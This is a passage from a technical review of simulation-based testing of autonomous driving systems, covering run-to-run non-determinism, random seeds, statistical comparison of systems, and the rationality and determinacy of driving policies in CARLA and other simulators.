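S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

The score is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so it can never rise, even if two runs become more alike again. It also falls quickly. In CARLA, the average score was below 10 percent after 12 seconds, when a trace has 480 entries. If every pair of entries were 99.5 percent similar, the score would be 0.995⁴⁸⁰, or 9 percent. Two runs can therefore score below 10 percent even if they look nearly the same throughout.

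MetaDrive's average score was 95.4 percent after two minutes. The 1,429 tests that never differed, 95.3 percent of the total, each scored exactly 100 percent, so the scores of the other 71 must have fallen almost to zero. The average therefore reflects large differences in a few tests, not a typical drift of about 5 percent between runs.

Small differences in a trace often leave the result unchanged. In 124 of the 220 CARLA tests, the infraction counts were the same in all ten runs.

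### Why some CARLA runs match exactly

Two other results seem to contradict the finding that CARLA runs differ almost immediately. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA test five times with the same seed, twice with exactly the same command. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then had one of two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. This agrees with what Chance and colleagues found about collisions. All five runs would fail a rule that forbids contact, so the game engine changed the score here but would not have changed that verdict.

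In the hard-braking test from *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, the rule-based PDM-Lite repeated its speed exactly, while the learned Think2Drive's speed varied with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. PDM-Lite's result shows that CARLA can repeat a whole test closely enough for one driver's speed to be identical each time. The experiment does not show whether Think2Drive made random choices or reacted to small differences in the simulation.

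The most likely explanation is that these researchers compared different things. Osikowicz and colleagues compared all the sensor output, including camera images and laser measurements. The other two groups probably compared movement data, such as position and speed. Amini and colleagues noticed that CARLA adds random noise to every camera frame, so two images can differ even when every car is in the same place.

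The type of driving system would then matter a great deal. PDM-Lite gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, so image noise cannot affect its commands. TransFuser++ drives with a camera and a laser scanner, so noise can affect its commands on every tick.

Noise would also account for the 211 tests in which the first observations differed, but not for the other nine, in which they matched even though random noise in every frame should have made them differ too. The studies may also have used different versions of CARLA, different traffic and differently loaded machines. The exact matches come from five runs of one test and three runs of another, too few to rule out rare differences like the three in 1,000 that Chance and colleagues saw.

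The Apollo result is easier to reconcile with the other findings, because different set-ups can be non-deterministic for different reasons. Apollo's variation arises between modules that exchange messages in real time, and a single neural network in synchronous mode does not have that source of variation.

Two simple experiments on the same set of tests would settle much of the question of whether differences start in the simulator or in the driving system. An evaluator could replay a fixed list of commands in the simulator several times and check whether the sensor data differed, then feed the same recorded sensor data to the driving system several times and check whether the commands differed. Chance and colleagues did something close to the first experiment, and Huai and colleagues did the second for Apollo's planner, but with different simulators and software. For Bench2Drive, it is still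 unclear how much of the variation starts in each.

A repeatable simulator makes it much easier to identify where run-to-run differences come from. In their warehouse experiments, Bulat and colleagues checked that Isaac Sim gave bit-for-bit identical results on their set-up, so any variation between runs had to come from the policy that steered the robot. They relied on this only for one version of the simulator on one type of graphics processor.

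### A fault in the simulator or in the driving system?

Amini and colleagues sorted the variation in the 40 CARLA tests they watched into three types. *Type I* variation breaks the laws of physics and occurred only in the test with the disappearing streets. *Type II* is physically possible but far from how the controller should behave, and occurred in the 11 tests with erratic vehicles. *Type III*, found in the other 28 tests, is normal driving that differs between runs.

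They recommend discarding only type I. In their view, the other two types could reveal real failures, and evaluators should investigate them.

All the type I and type II cases came from tests with CARLA's built-in autopilot, and every Pylot case was type III. The authors attribute types I and II to the simulator. For type III, they suspect image noise or the timing between the simulator and the driving system. They conclude that the driving systems did not contribute to the flakiness, because the neural networks gave the same output for the same input. They also say they did not establish the root causes, and some cases remain puzzling. In four autopilot tests, the behaviour depended on small shifts in when the traffic lights changed, even though the authors had fixed the lights' starting states and used a constant seed for their timing.

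Their conclusion about the driving systems is correct only in a narrow sense. The software turned the first difference between runs into a collision, even though it may not have produced that difference. No real camera delivers exactly the same image twice. If a driving system crosses safely with one pattern of faint image noise and hits a van with another, its decision was fragile. A perfectly repeatable simulator would have shown only one of the two outcomes, so testers would have missed this.

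This argument has limits. Simulated noise may not resemble the noise of a real camera, so a system could be fragile in CARLA and robust on the road, or the reverse. If a background car takes different paths in two runs, the driving system may respond sensibly in both, and both verdicts may be correct. Erratic physics after a collision is a fault in the simulator, whichever driving system is in the car.

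Delays in the messages between Apollo's modules vary both in simulation and on a real car's computer. Apollo hit the waiting car in 4 of 20 simulated runs, which is good evidence that ordinary variation in timing can lead it to a dangerous plan. It is much weaker evidence that this would happen 20 percent of the time on the road, because the delays in a car may be shorter, longer or more regular than those on the test machine.

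When a failure probability depends on unintentional non-determinism, the simulator and the computer determine the size of the disturbances, and nobody chose that size to match real driving. In Chance and colleagues' experiment, cars that never collided stayed within a centimetre from run to run on a lightly loaded machine but exceeded that limit on a busy one. A driving system close to a decision threshold could therefore fail more or less often depending on what else the computer was running.

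## What a random seed fixes and what it leaves free

Evaluators usually deal with run-to-run differences by repeating their tests with several random seeds and reporting an average and a spread, such as a driving score of 95.92 ± 0.40. That spread can mean different things, because a driving experiment can involve three kinds of seed and papers often mention only "three seeds" without specifying which kind.

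### Traffic, action and training seeds

The *traffic seed*, also called the scenario seed, controls the simulator's random choices. In the left-turn test, it might set where the oncoming cars start and how cautiously each one drives.

An *action-sampling seed* matters only if the driving system itself makes random choices. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, EnDfuser. For each new set of sensor data, it turns 128 sets of random numbers into 128 candidate paths for the next two seconds and follows one of them. A different seed gives different candidates even if the sensor data is identical.

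The *training seed* takes effect before any test starts. It usually sets the neural network's starting values and the order of the training examples, so changing it produces a different driving system.

| Seed | What it is meant to hold constant | What can still vary | What a spread over several seeds describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The simulator's random choices | Unintentional differences in the simulator; the driving system's random choices | How one system copes with different traffic |
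| Action-sampling | The driving system's random choices | The traffic and the simulator | How consistently one system acts in one situation |
| Training | The random choices made during training | Everything that happens in the test runs | How much systems trained in the same way differ |

The spread in results across training seeds helps a researcher judge whether a training method tends to produce good driving systems. It is less helpful in deciding whether to release one particular system, because a car will run only one of the systems trained. Suppose three training seeds produce systems that fail 1, 1 and 10 percent of left turns. The average is 4 percent, but none of the three systems fails at that rate.

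Average scores can hide such differences. Bulat and colleagues tested three saved versions of PlanT 2.0, a driving system that gets the positions of objects directly from the simulator. The versions had similar average driving scores (72.6, 71.4 and 70.4), but when two parked cars left too little room to pass safely, one stopped in 3 of 12 runs and the others never stopped.

### Repeated runs in CARLA and Isaac Sim

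A fixed traffic seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, so Bulat and colleagues treated every run as an independent draw. They tested each driving system three times at each corridor width, once per traffic seed (0, 1 and 2), and pooled the results.

If a system passes two of those three runs, the traffic may have been harder in the one it failed, or it might have passed on another try with the same seed. One run per seed is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The pooled pass rate still estimates the chance of passing when both the traffic and the simulator's uncontrolled variation vary randomly.

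The traffic seed matters more in some tests than in others. In the corridor between two parked cars, CARLA's rule-based expert driver started driving through at the same width, about 3.14 metres, with all three seeds. In the left-turn tests, the seed could change the task itself, because congestion stretched some of the short gaps between oncoming cars. The researchers therefore measured the gaps each seed actually produced. Even with the same test settings, the correct decision could be to go under one seed and wait under another, so a good driver may behave differently from seed to seed.

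The simulator used for the warehouse robot, Isaac Sim, by contrast, repeats exactly. The researchers ran the robot five times at each gap. If it gets through in only three of the five runs, the random choices of its steering policy caused the difference. Fixing the action-sampling seed as well would produce five identical runs.

This makes the result easy to interpret, but it covers a narrow set of conditions. The robot passed cleanly in 40 of 115 runs at gaps wide enough for it. The 115 runs consist of five at each of 23 gaps, so they provide much less information than runs in 115 different situations would. They also do not show what the robot would do if it started ten centimetres further left.

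### How driving studies use seeds

In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022) ran each of their final driving systems three times on ten long CARLA routes. The trained systems averaged between 16.8 and 32.2 points, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 4.8. The hand-written expert that had produced the training data averaged 46.8 points and had the largest standard deviation, 7.2. The expert has no training seed, so all of its spread came from the test runs.

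Two versions of the same system, trained on the same data with different training seeds, scored 26.3 and 17.5 at the end of training. Some of that gap may be due to chance, given how much scores varied between test runs.

A seed can also affect which version of a system researchers test. Klingner and colleagues saved a version every five passes through the training data and picked the one that drove best on separate validation routes. When they repeated the validation with a different seed for the system with the most training data, they picked a version that scored 20.5 on the test routes instead of 26.7.

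Later studies repeated both the training and the tests. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained each TransFuser++ design with three seeds and evaluated each trained system three times. Wintel and colleagues also used three training seeds but evaluated each system nine times.

Extra evaluations reduce only part of the uncertainty. Let σ_T be the standard deviation between the true average scores of systems trained with different seeds, and σ_R the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one system. With k training seeds and m evaluations of each system, the standard error of the overall average, which measures its typical distance from the true value, is

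√(σ_T² / k + σ_R² / (k × m))

If the standard deviation is 6 points both between training seeds and between evaluations of the same system, three seeds with three evaluations each give a standard error of 4.0. Nine evaluations per seed lower it only to 3.7, and no number of evaluations brings it below 3.5. Nine seeds with one evaluation each would give 2.8. Researchers often prefer more evaluations anyway because training another system usually costs much more than running another evaluation.

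With three training seeds, even large differences can be hard to interpret. Jaeger and colleagues added shifted and rotated camera images to the training data, and the mean driving score rose from 43 to 49, with standard deviations across seeds of 6 and 8. The standard error of that six-point difference is about 5.8, so the scores alone are weak evidence of an improvement. Collisions with static objects also fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

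The spreads are uncertain too. Another design in the same study scored 50 ± 3, but this is only weak evidence that it gives more consistent results than the one that scored 49 ± 8. With three seeds each, two equally variable designs with normally distributed scores would have spreads that differ by at least that ratio about a quarter of the time.

### When three training seeds are not enough

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how results change with the number of training seeds. They trained with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. The 95 percent confidence interval was about ±90 percent of the average score with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five.

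On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. The first three runs happened to give similar scores, and the next 17 showed that the true spread was much larger. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimated from three seeds is less than half the true value about 22 percent of the time, and it is impossible to tell from those three scores alone whether this has happened.

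Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found a similar problem in driving. They trained driving systems in MetaDrive and counted a test drive as a catastrophe if its total penalty from events such as collisions was more than four times the allowed limit. When they trained their new method a second time with the same settings, the catastrophe rates of the two sets of systems differed by 7.5 percentage points on easy roads, 6.8 on medium and 8.2 on hard.

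These gaps must come from training, because the tests were repeatable. MetaDrive's scenario seed fixes the map but not the traffic, and a simulator that stays open between episodes can carry information from one to the next. The researchers therefore fixed the traffic separately and started a new simulator for every episode. They repeated five episodes this way and got identical results.

Variation between training runs would be expected to produce gaps of about this size. On hard roads, individual systems' catastrophe rates ranged from 0 to 48 percent, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The two sets contained ten and five systems, so the expected standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points.

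Training twice with the same seed did not produce the same system. Four seeds appeared in both sets for the hard roads, and the catastrophe rates over those four differed by 11.5 points between the sets. One likely reason is that the scenario seed did not control the traffic during training, so the traffic remained random.

In the study's main result, the standard method had a catastrophe rate of 31.6 percent on hard roads and the new method 19.4 percent, with ten training seeds each. The second set of systems trained with the new method had a rate of 27.6 percent, which would shrink the improvement from 12.2 points to 4. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but its size is imprecise. That seems fair for the ten-seed comparison, though the second set makes a small effect more plausible than it would seem from the 12.2-point improvement alone.

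Some simulators offer no working seed. In Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator in the same study, requesting the same seed twice gave different starting positions, so the researchers could only run more episodes, 200 per trained system, and treat them as separate random draws.

### When a difference between two systems is real

Evaluators usually use *pairing* to make a comparison between two driving systems more precise. They run both systems on the same tests with the same seeds and look at the difference in scores on each test. A hard route lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

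Testing two systems on the same routes helps more when they share more of the variation in their scores. Suppose route difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck in each run varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. If the two systems drive different random routes, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × (20² + 10²) = 1,000. If they drive the same route, difficulty cancels and the variance is 2 × 10² = 200, so the evaluator needs a fifth as many routes for the same precision. With standard deviations of 10 for difficulty and 20 for luck, using the same route lowers the variance only from 1,000 to 800.

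If a traffic seed reproduced the traffic exactly, two systems tested with the same seed would share some of that luck, and pairing their runs could remove the shared part. When the seed does not fix the run, as in CARLA, each system's luck is separate and pairing cannot remove it. Even a perfectly repeatable simulator may not give two systems the same traffic, because background drivers react to the ego vehicle. If all random choices come from a single sequence, one extra choice early in the run can also change every later one.

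Suppose two equally good systems each drive 220 routes once. On 40 of the routes, each system has an even chance of passing, and on the rest both always get the same verdict. The difference between their pass counts then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 routes, or 2 percentage points. Pairing the results by route does not reduce this standard deviation.

A recent comparison on Bench2Drive shows what pairing can achieve with few seeds. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, added a component to an existing driving system that gives some parts of the scene more weight than others. For comparison, they trained a version that weights all parts equally. The driving scores over 220 routes were:

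| Training seed | MOVER | Equal weighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.61 | 96.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 95.83 | 95.48 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 97.12 | 96.02 | 1.10 |
| Average | 96.52 | 95.92 | 0.60 |

MOVER was ahead with every seed, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its average lead runs from −0.47 to 1.67. An unpaired calculation from the same scores gives −0.62 to 1.82. Pairing cuts the standard error from 0.44 to 0.25, but the interval shrinks much less because three differences give a poor estimate of their spread, and the formula widens the interval to account for that.

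Winning with all three seeds is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If neither version were better, one of them would still win all three comparisons a quarter of the time. It would take six wins out of six to bring that probability below 5 percent. Li and colleagues therefore describe the gain as consistent in direction but not statistically significant.

The choice of baseline mattered as well. The published average for the system they built on was 96.34, only 0.18 points below MOVER's.

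Pairing by training seed needs more caution than pairing by test. Two systems with the same training seed may start from similar values, but different designs can use the random numbers differently. In the MOVER study, seed 1 gave the lowest score for both versions in the table and for two other systems, one of them with a quite different design. This could be a coincidence, since such a match would occur by chance about 1 time in 27. The simulator conditions could also have changed along with the training seed, in which case the spread over "training seeds" partly reflects the test conditions.

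The MetaDrive results show no benefit from matching training seeds. Across the ten seeds on hard roads, the two methods' catastrophe rates correlate at about −0.3, which is hard to distinguish from zero with ten pairs. The 95 percent interval for the change in catastrophe rate under the new method runs from a 25-point reduction to a 1-point increase if runs are paired by seed, and from a 23-point reduction to a 2-point reduction if they are not. Tetteh and Fleming treated the two groups as independent, which suits these data better. They also note that the new method had the lower rate with nine of the ten seeds. If sharing a seed number gives the two systems nothing in common, that count depends on an arbitrary pairing of runs.

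### Reporting the best seed

Choosing which result to report can make equally good systems appear different. If five equally good systems have normally distributed scores, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of three will average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54.

MOVER's scores have a standard deviation of 0.65 points across seeds, so picking the best of five seeds would add about 0.75 points, more than its average lead of 0.60 points over equal weighting. Comparing MOVER's best seed with the average for equal weighting would have doubled the apparent lead to 1.20 points. Li and colleagues report all three seeds and give detailed results for seed 0, although seed 2 scored higher.

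The same effect arises when researchers choose a setting by its test score. Wintel and colleagues added a rule that makes EnDfuser brake when its candidate paths differ too much in speed. They tried several thresholds for this difference and reported the best-scoring configurations. The rule raised the driving score by 1.7 percent on one benchmark, but some of that gain may come from picking a threshold that scored well by chance.

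Choosing the seeds in advance prevents this. Bulat and colleagues used traffic seeds 0 to 2 for every driving system, and if they had run more seeds, they counted only those three.

A developer can still train five systems and release the best one. If the systems really differ, this improves the product. The chosen system needs a new score from tests that weren't used to choose it, because its original score is probably too high. The new score describes only that system, so the average over all five is a better guide to what the training method will produce next time.

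### What a report has to state about its seeds

The equal-weighting version in the MOVER study scored 95.92 ± 0.40, where 0.40 is the standard deviation over three training seeds. A researcher could report the same three scores with ± 0.23 as the standard error or ± 0.98 as a 95 percent confidence interval. A second formula for the standard deviation, which divides by three instead of two, gives ± 0.32. Tetteh and Fleming use this second formula for their training results, which makes a spread over three seeds look 18 percent smaller.

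To interpret a spread, a reader needs to know:

- which kinds of seed the researchers changed, how many values of each they used, and how many runs they made with each combination
- whether they checked that repeating a seed repeats the run and, for a training seed, the trained system
- which of these measures the ± figure is, and whether it describes single runs, trained systems or an average
- whether they chose the seeds before seeing any results, and whether they left out any runs
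- the score for each seed, along with which tests and seeds the compared systems shared.

The individual scores take up little space and let readers check the rest. The paired and unpaired intervals for MOVER both come from six published numbers.

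## Why a driving system can fail an easier test than one it passed

In Gao and colleagues' tests, small changes to the start of a turn often changed the verdict, even though each stored run replayed exactly. Some of those changes made the turn harder, so a failure would not be surprising. A failure is surprising if the driving system passed a harder test. Identifying such a failure requires a definition of difficulty that does not depend on how the system performed.

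### What makes one test harder than another

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, base their definition on what a test leaves a driver free to do. Take all the ways of driving through a test that are safe for a given car. Test A is at least as hard as test B if every way of driving that is safe in A is also safe in B:

safe(A) ⊆ safe(B)

Suppose two left-turn tests differ only in the distance to the oncoming van, which is 60 metres in test A and 80 metres in test B. Any turn that clears the van's path in time in A would also clear it in time in B. A driving system that passes A by turning and then fails B could have passed B by making the same turn.

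In some pairs of tests, neither is easier than the other. If test A has a larger gap in traffic but a parked car just beyond the junction, and test B has a smaller gap but a clear road, each may allow manoeuvres that are unsafe in the other.

The comparison assumes that other road users move the same way whatever the ego vehicle does. Li and colleagues therefore choose situations in which the ego vehicle has to give way, so they can script the other vehicles' movements in advance. They also require that a safe way through the test exists, which many test generators do not check. They cite an analysis of one such generator, AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes.

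### The hardest merge or crossing a car can pass

The ego vehicle's route meets a priority road at a *conflict point*. One car is approaching that point on the priority road, and another is on the ego vehicle's route beyond it. In the worst case, the approaching car drives at the speed limit and the car ahead does not move, since any other behaviour leaves more room. Four numbers then describe the test: the ego vehicle's distance from the conflict point (x_e), its speed (v_e), the approaching car's distance from the conflict point (x_a), and the length of free road beyond that point (x_f).

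Whether the ego vehicle can go first depends on three properties of the car:

- T(x, v), the time it needs to cover distance x when accelerating from speed v
- V(x, v), the speed it has reached by then
- B(v), the distance it needs to stop from speed v.

Waiting is safe if the ego vehicle can stop before the conflict point, so B(v_e) ≤ x_e. Going is safe if it reaches the conflict point before the approaching car and can still stop behind the stationary one. With L as the speed limit on the priority road, the smallest distances that allow this are:

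x_a = L × T(x_e, v_e)

x_f = B(V(x_e, v_e))

For example, an ego vehicle that starts from rest 10 metres before the conflict point and accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches it in √(2 × 10 / 2) = 3.16 seconds. A car approaching at 14 m/s covers 44.3 metres in that time, so it must start at least that far away. The ego vehicle arrives at 6.3 m/s and, braking at 4 m/s², needs 6.3² / (2 × 4), or about 5 metres, to stop. The hardest test it can pass by going first therefore has x_a = 44.3 metres and x_f = 5 metres.

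This calculation treats cars as points, and at exactly 44.3 metres both cars would reach the conflict point at the same moment. The earlier experiments in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) used stricter conditions. At a crossing, the ego vehicle had to clear a 24-metre zone before the other car arrived. That raises the required distance in the example to 81.6 metres and the free road to 17 metres. For a merge, they added the distance the approaching car needs to brake behind the ego vehicle, for a total of 68.8 metres if that car also brakes at 4 m/s².

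A test can also be too easy to be informative. If the same car is already moving at 5 m/s, it can reach the conflict point in 1.53 seconds by accelerating or in 2 seconds by holding its speed. To cross first, it can accelerate if the approaching car is at least 21.4 metres away, or hold its speed if the approaching car is at least 28 metres away. Beyond 28 metres, a driving system that ignored the other car would still cross first, so a pass would be weak evidence of good judgement.

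### Rationality, determinacy and determinism

A driving system is *rational*, in Li and colleagues' sense, if passing a harder test implies passing every easier one of the same kind. For a fixed x_e and v_e:

if it passes at (x_a, x_f), it passes at every (x_a′, x_f′) with x_a′ ≥ x_a and x_f′ ≥ x_f

When a rational system passes the hardest passable test, this shows that it would also pass every test that gives it more room. An evaluator has to try many combinations of distances if a system is not rational. The 2024 experiments included 14,506 tests on four driving systems.

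*Determinacy* concerns a single test cut into pieces. Let qᵢ be the ego vehicle's state at tick i and sᵢ the state of everything around it. Suppose a run that starts from q₀ takes the ego vehicle through q₀, q₁, …, qₙ. The system is determinate if, for every i:

a new run that starts from qᵢ, with surroundings sᵢ, …, sₙ, takes it through qᵢ, …, qₙ

Braking at a constant rate has this property. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 50 metres. After 21.9 metres it has slowed to 15 m/s, and it needs another 28.1 metres to stop, the same distance as if it had started braking at 15 m/s.

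Neither property is the same as determinism.

| Property | What an evaluator compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Two runs of the same test | The ego vehicle crosses in one run and waits in the next |
| Rationality | A harder and an easier test | It crosses safely with a 50-metre gap and crashes with a 70-metre gap |
| Determinacy | A full run and a run started partway through it | It stops in time from 20 m/s but hits the obstacle when the test starts at 15 m/s |

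A deterministic program can violate rationality and determinacy in the same way on every run. A nondeterministic system can still pass every easier test, for example if it chooses at random between two safe paths.

### Results for eight driving systems

Li and colleagues report results for four modular systems: Apollo, the open-source Autoware, CARLA's built-in autopilot, and the autopilot that comes with the LGSVL simulator. The four learned systems are TransFuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive, which contains a large language model. The researchers had tested these four separately in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025).

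Failures are classified by where they occur. As the distances grow, a driving system should switch from waiting to going. Failures around that switch are *transition failures*. If the system goes safely in one test but fails in an easier one with more room, that failure is an *irrational safety failure*. In the table, the first number is the percentage of tests with a transition failure, and a number after a plus sign is the percentage with an irrational safety failure. "Never went" means the ego vehicle waited at every distance.

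| System | Merge | Lane change | Crossing, yield sign | Crossing, traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8 | 29.4 + 3.9 | 55.4 | 27.9 |
| Autoware | 18.0 | Never went | 38.8 | 16.7 |
| CARLA autopilot | 9.0 | 17.5; never went from half the starting speeds | 47.5 | Never went from half the starting speeds |
| LGSVL autopilot | 31.5 | 10.5 | 58.1 | Always failed |
| InterFuser | 5.1 + 1.7 | 12.5 + 3.8 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
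| MILE | 9.5 | Never went | 60.3 | 16.0 + 7.3 |
| TransFuser | 6.8 + 4.2 | Never went | 71.5 | Never went |
| LMDrive | 2.5 + 4.9 | Never went | Always failed | Always failed |

The 2025 paper gives 61.2 percent for Autoware at yield signs, but this seems to be the pass rate. The 2024 counts show 329 failures in 849 tests, or 38.8 percent, and the remaining 61.2 percent were safe.

All four learned systems had irrational safety failures in at least one situation, but Apollo was the only modular system that did. Its rate of 3.9 percent, though, is well within the learned systems' range of 1.7 to 7.3 percent. InterFuser had these failures even though a rule-based safety module adjusts the speed its neural network proposes. Apollo also waited in 12.7 percent of merges despite having gone safely with less room. Counting these waits as well, five of the eight systems are not rational.

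These percentages include failures without a crash. At a yield-sign crossing, a test also counts as failed if two vehicles are in the crossing zone at once or the ego vehicle stops inside it. Apollo failed 500 yield-sign tests without a collision. Of its 894 lane-change failures, 667 occurred because the software could not find a feasible plan, 212 occurred because the car stopped partway and blocked the other lane, and only 15 were collisions.

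The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose which distances to test. They started with distances 40 metres apart and added tests wherever the result changed from waiting to going. This concentrates tests where systems are most likely to fail, so a figure like 71.5 percent does not estimate the share of crossings that TransFuser would get wrong in ordinary traffic.

Fewer systems passed the determinacy checks. Only the LGSVL autopilot had a determinate braking policy, and none of the eight systems had a determinate acceleration policy.

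### A choice between waiting and going

A small error in judging a gap is harmless if a driving system waits, but it can cause a crash if the system sets off. Suppose the car in the worked example plans as if it could accelerate at 2.5 m/s², but can manage only 2 m/s². It calculates that it will reach the conflict point in 2.83 seconds, so it accepts any gap above 39.6 metres. It therefore waits safely when the gap is 39 metres, but sets off when the gap is 42 metres and reaches the conflict point too late. Above 44.3 metres, it gets there in time despite the error.

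Autoware showed this pattern when merging from a standstill with at least 20 metres of free road ahead. It waited when the approaching car was 200 metres away. When the car was 205 metres away, Autoware pulled out and hit it, but at 210 metres it merged safely. Li and colleagues calculated that a safe merge was possible whenever the car was at least 60.3 metres away, so waiting at 200 metres was very cautious.

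Whether the crash at 205 metres counts as failing an easier test depends on the verdict rule. If the rule forbids only collisions, Autoware passed the harder test at 200 metres by waiting and then failed the easier one. Li and colleagues classify the crash as a transition failure because Autoware had not yet gone ahead safely in a harder test. Under a collision-only rule, many of the transition failures in the table would also count as failing an easier test, and the share of irrational failures would be much larger than 1.7 to 7.3 percent.

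A system may also switch more than once. In lane-change tests at 15 m/s with 200 metres of free road in the other lane, Apollo's results changed as the car behind started further away:

- up to 65 metres: waits safely
- 70 to 80 metres: starts to change lanes, then the software fails
- 85 to 160 metres: waits safely
- 165 to 175 metres: fails again
- 180 metres and above: changes lanes safely

A rule with a single distance threshold could not produce this sequence. Apollo's planner must be reacting to something else that changes with distance, such as the other car's position when the planner updates its plan.

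In some tests, the other car's behaviour is part of the explanation. The definition of difficulty assumes scripted traffic, but in these experiments software also drove the approaching car and reacted to the ego vehicle. Apollo's excessive waiting in merges at 15 m/s is an example. When the approaching car started 65 to 80 metres away, it had no time to move sideways within its lane, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle in. When it started further away, it steered around the ego vehicle and went first. The ego vehicle had stopped at the edge of the main road in both cases, so the difference that Li and colleagues label irrational came at least partly from the approaching car's behaviour.

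More free road after a merge can even make the test harder. In one set of tests, Apollo merged from a standstill while the other car approached from 90 metres away. It merged safely with 5 to 30 metres of free road beyond the merge point, waited with 35 to 85 metres, and crashed in all eight tests with 90 metres or more. Judged by free road alone, those eight tests were easier than the ones it passed, but a longer free stretch also lets the approaching car come in faster, because it has more room to stop behind the stationary car. A safe way of merging in front of a slow car may not be safe in front of a fast one, and then the two tests can't be ranked by difficulty. Scripting the approaching car's speed would remove this ambiguity.

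### Reacting to things that should not matter

Two tests are equally hard if exactly the same ways of driving are safe in both. Li and colleagues report that some driving systems pass a test and then fail it when the whole scene is rotated on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged. Rotation can change the background and the direction of the light in the images a camera-based system uses. A system that gets exact positions from the simulator would receive different coordinates, and differences in rounding could change a close decision.

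Adding a vehicle can have a similar effect. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. With a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, though a car further back should not make merging first unsafe. The result is only a delay, but it means a pass in light traffic is weak evidence of how LMDrive will act when more cars are in view.

Camera noise cannot explain every case of this kind. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a driving system of the same name, which receives a list of objects instead of images. They moved or deleted objects in the list to see how the planned path changed. In the original scene, a construction site marked by a warning sign with cones behind it blocked the ego vehicle's lane. When they moved the site into the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve as if its own lane were blocked.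 When they left the site in place but removed the cones, it planned no way around the sign.

The second change, removing the cones, makes the test easier by the definition above, because any path that avoids the sign and the cones also avoids the sign alone. PlanT 2.0 passed with the cones present but failed without them. Construction sites in its training data looked much alike, and it had apparently learned to swerve in response to cones. These examples come from a few altered scenes and don't give a failure rate, but they identify a cause more directly than the percentages for the eight systems do.

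Gerstenecker and colleagues found another failure that looks similar but does not violate rationality. PlanT 2.0 planned a good path around an obstacle from a moderate distance, but when it started closer, it did not steer more sharply and its path ran into the obstacle. Starting closer is harder, so a rational system could fail there too. PlanT 2.0 had learned from a rule-based driver that almost always changed lanes along the same curve, so it had few examples of sharper curves to learn from.

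Learned systems can also be fragile on a real road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live camera images of a full-size car on a street with a 30 km/h limit. Some alterations that had barely affected the steering model's output on recorded images still caused failures when the model drove the car. The experiment did not compare easier and harder tests, but it suggests that sensitivity to small image changes is not limited to simulators.

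### What a restart leaves out

The largest differences in the determinacy checks came from braking. Li and colleagues compared a car that had slowed from 30 m/s to 27.5 m/s with one that started braking at 27.5 m/s. The second car needed 26.0 metres more to stop with Apollo and 22.1 metres more with Autoware.

In the 2024 figures, a car driven by Apollo that brakes from 20 m/s needs another 20.4 metres to stop once it has slowed to 15 m/s, but a car that starts the test at 15 m/s needs 31.7 metres. This is because Apollo increases its braking gradually, by at most 4 m/s² each second, so it takes 1.5 seconds to reach its maximum of 6 m/s². The first car is already braking fully when it reaches 15 m/s, while the second starts with no braking and covers about 20 metres as the braking builds up.

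The two cars have the same position and speed, but they are not in the same physical state, because one is already braking hard. If the description of the state included the current deceleration, Apollo's braking would probably be determinate. Real brakes also need time to build up force, and passengers would dislike having that delay removed. The 26 metres are therefore weak evidence of poor design. They still matter for choosing tests, because a car cruising at 15 m/s may suddenly have to stop, and a successful stop from 20 m/s does not show that it can do so in the distance the braking car had left at 15 m/s.

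Restarting a test partway through can also turn a pass into a crash. CARLA's autopilot began one crossing test at 5 m/s and passed. After 2.7 metres, it was moving at 6.3 m/s and the approaching car was 20.75 metres from the crossing. When Li and colleagues started a new run from those values, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the approaching car. A new run with the same speeds and positions may not restore the engine's state or the data the controller had stored from earlier simulation steps.

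Learned systems can lose even more information in a restart. TransFuser, InterFuser and LMDrive each turn a planned path into commands with a standard type of controller whose output depends partly on past errors. A system that judges the speed of other cars from several successive images has no earlier images at the start of a run. CARLA's standard evaluation also starts the ego vehicle from rest, so Li and colleagues had to modify the simulator to let cars begin a test in motion. A learned system may never have been trained on runs in which its car is already moving in the first image.

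If the restart restored the system's complete memory and the simulator's complete state, a deterministic system would continue exactly as before, and only a non-deterministic system could fail. That would make the restart fair but defeat its purpose. Determinacy in Li and colleagues' sense is a stronger requirement, because the visible positions and speeds alone must determine what the system does next.

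A car with cameras sometimes needs memory to drive safely. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a good driving system should remember the pedestrian and slow down. If the test restarts at that moment, the system has no way of knowing that anyone is there, so the restarted run differs from the uninterrupted one.

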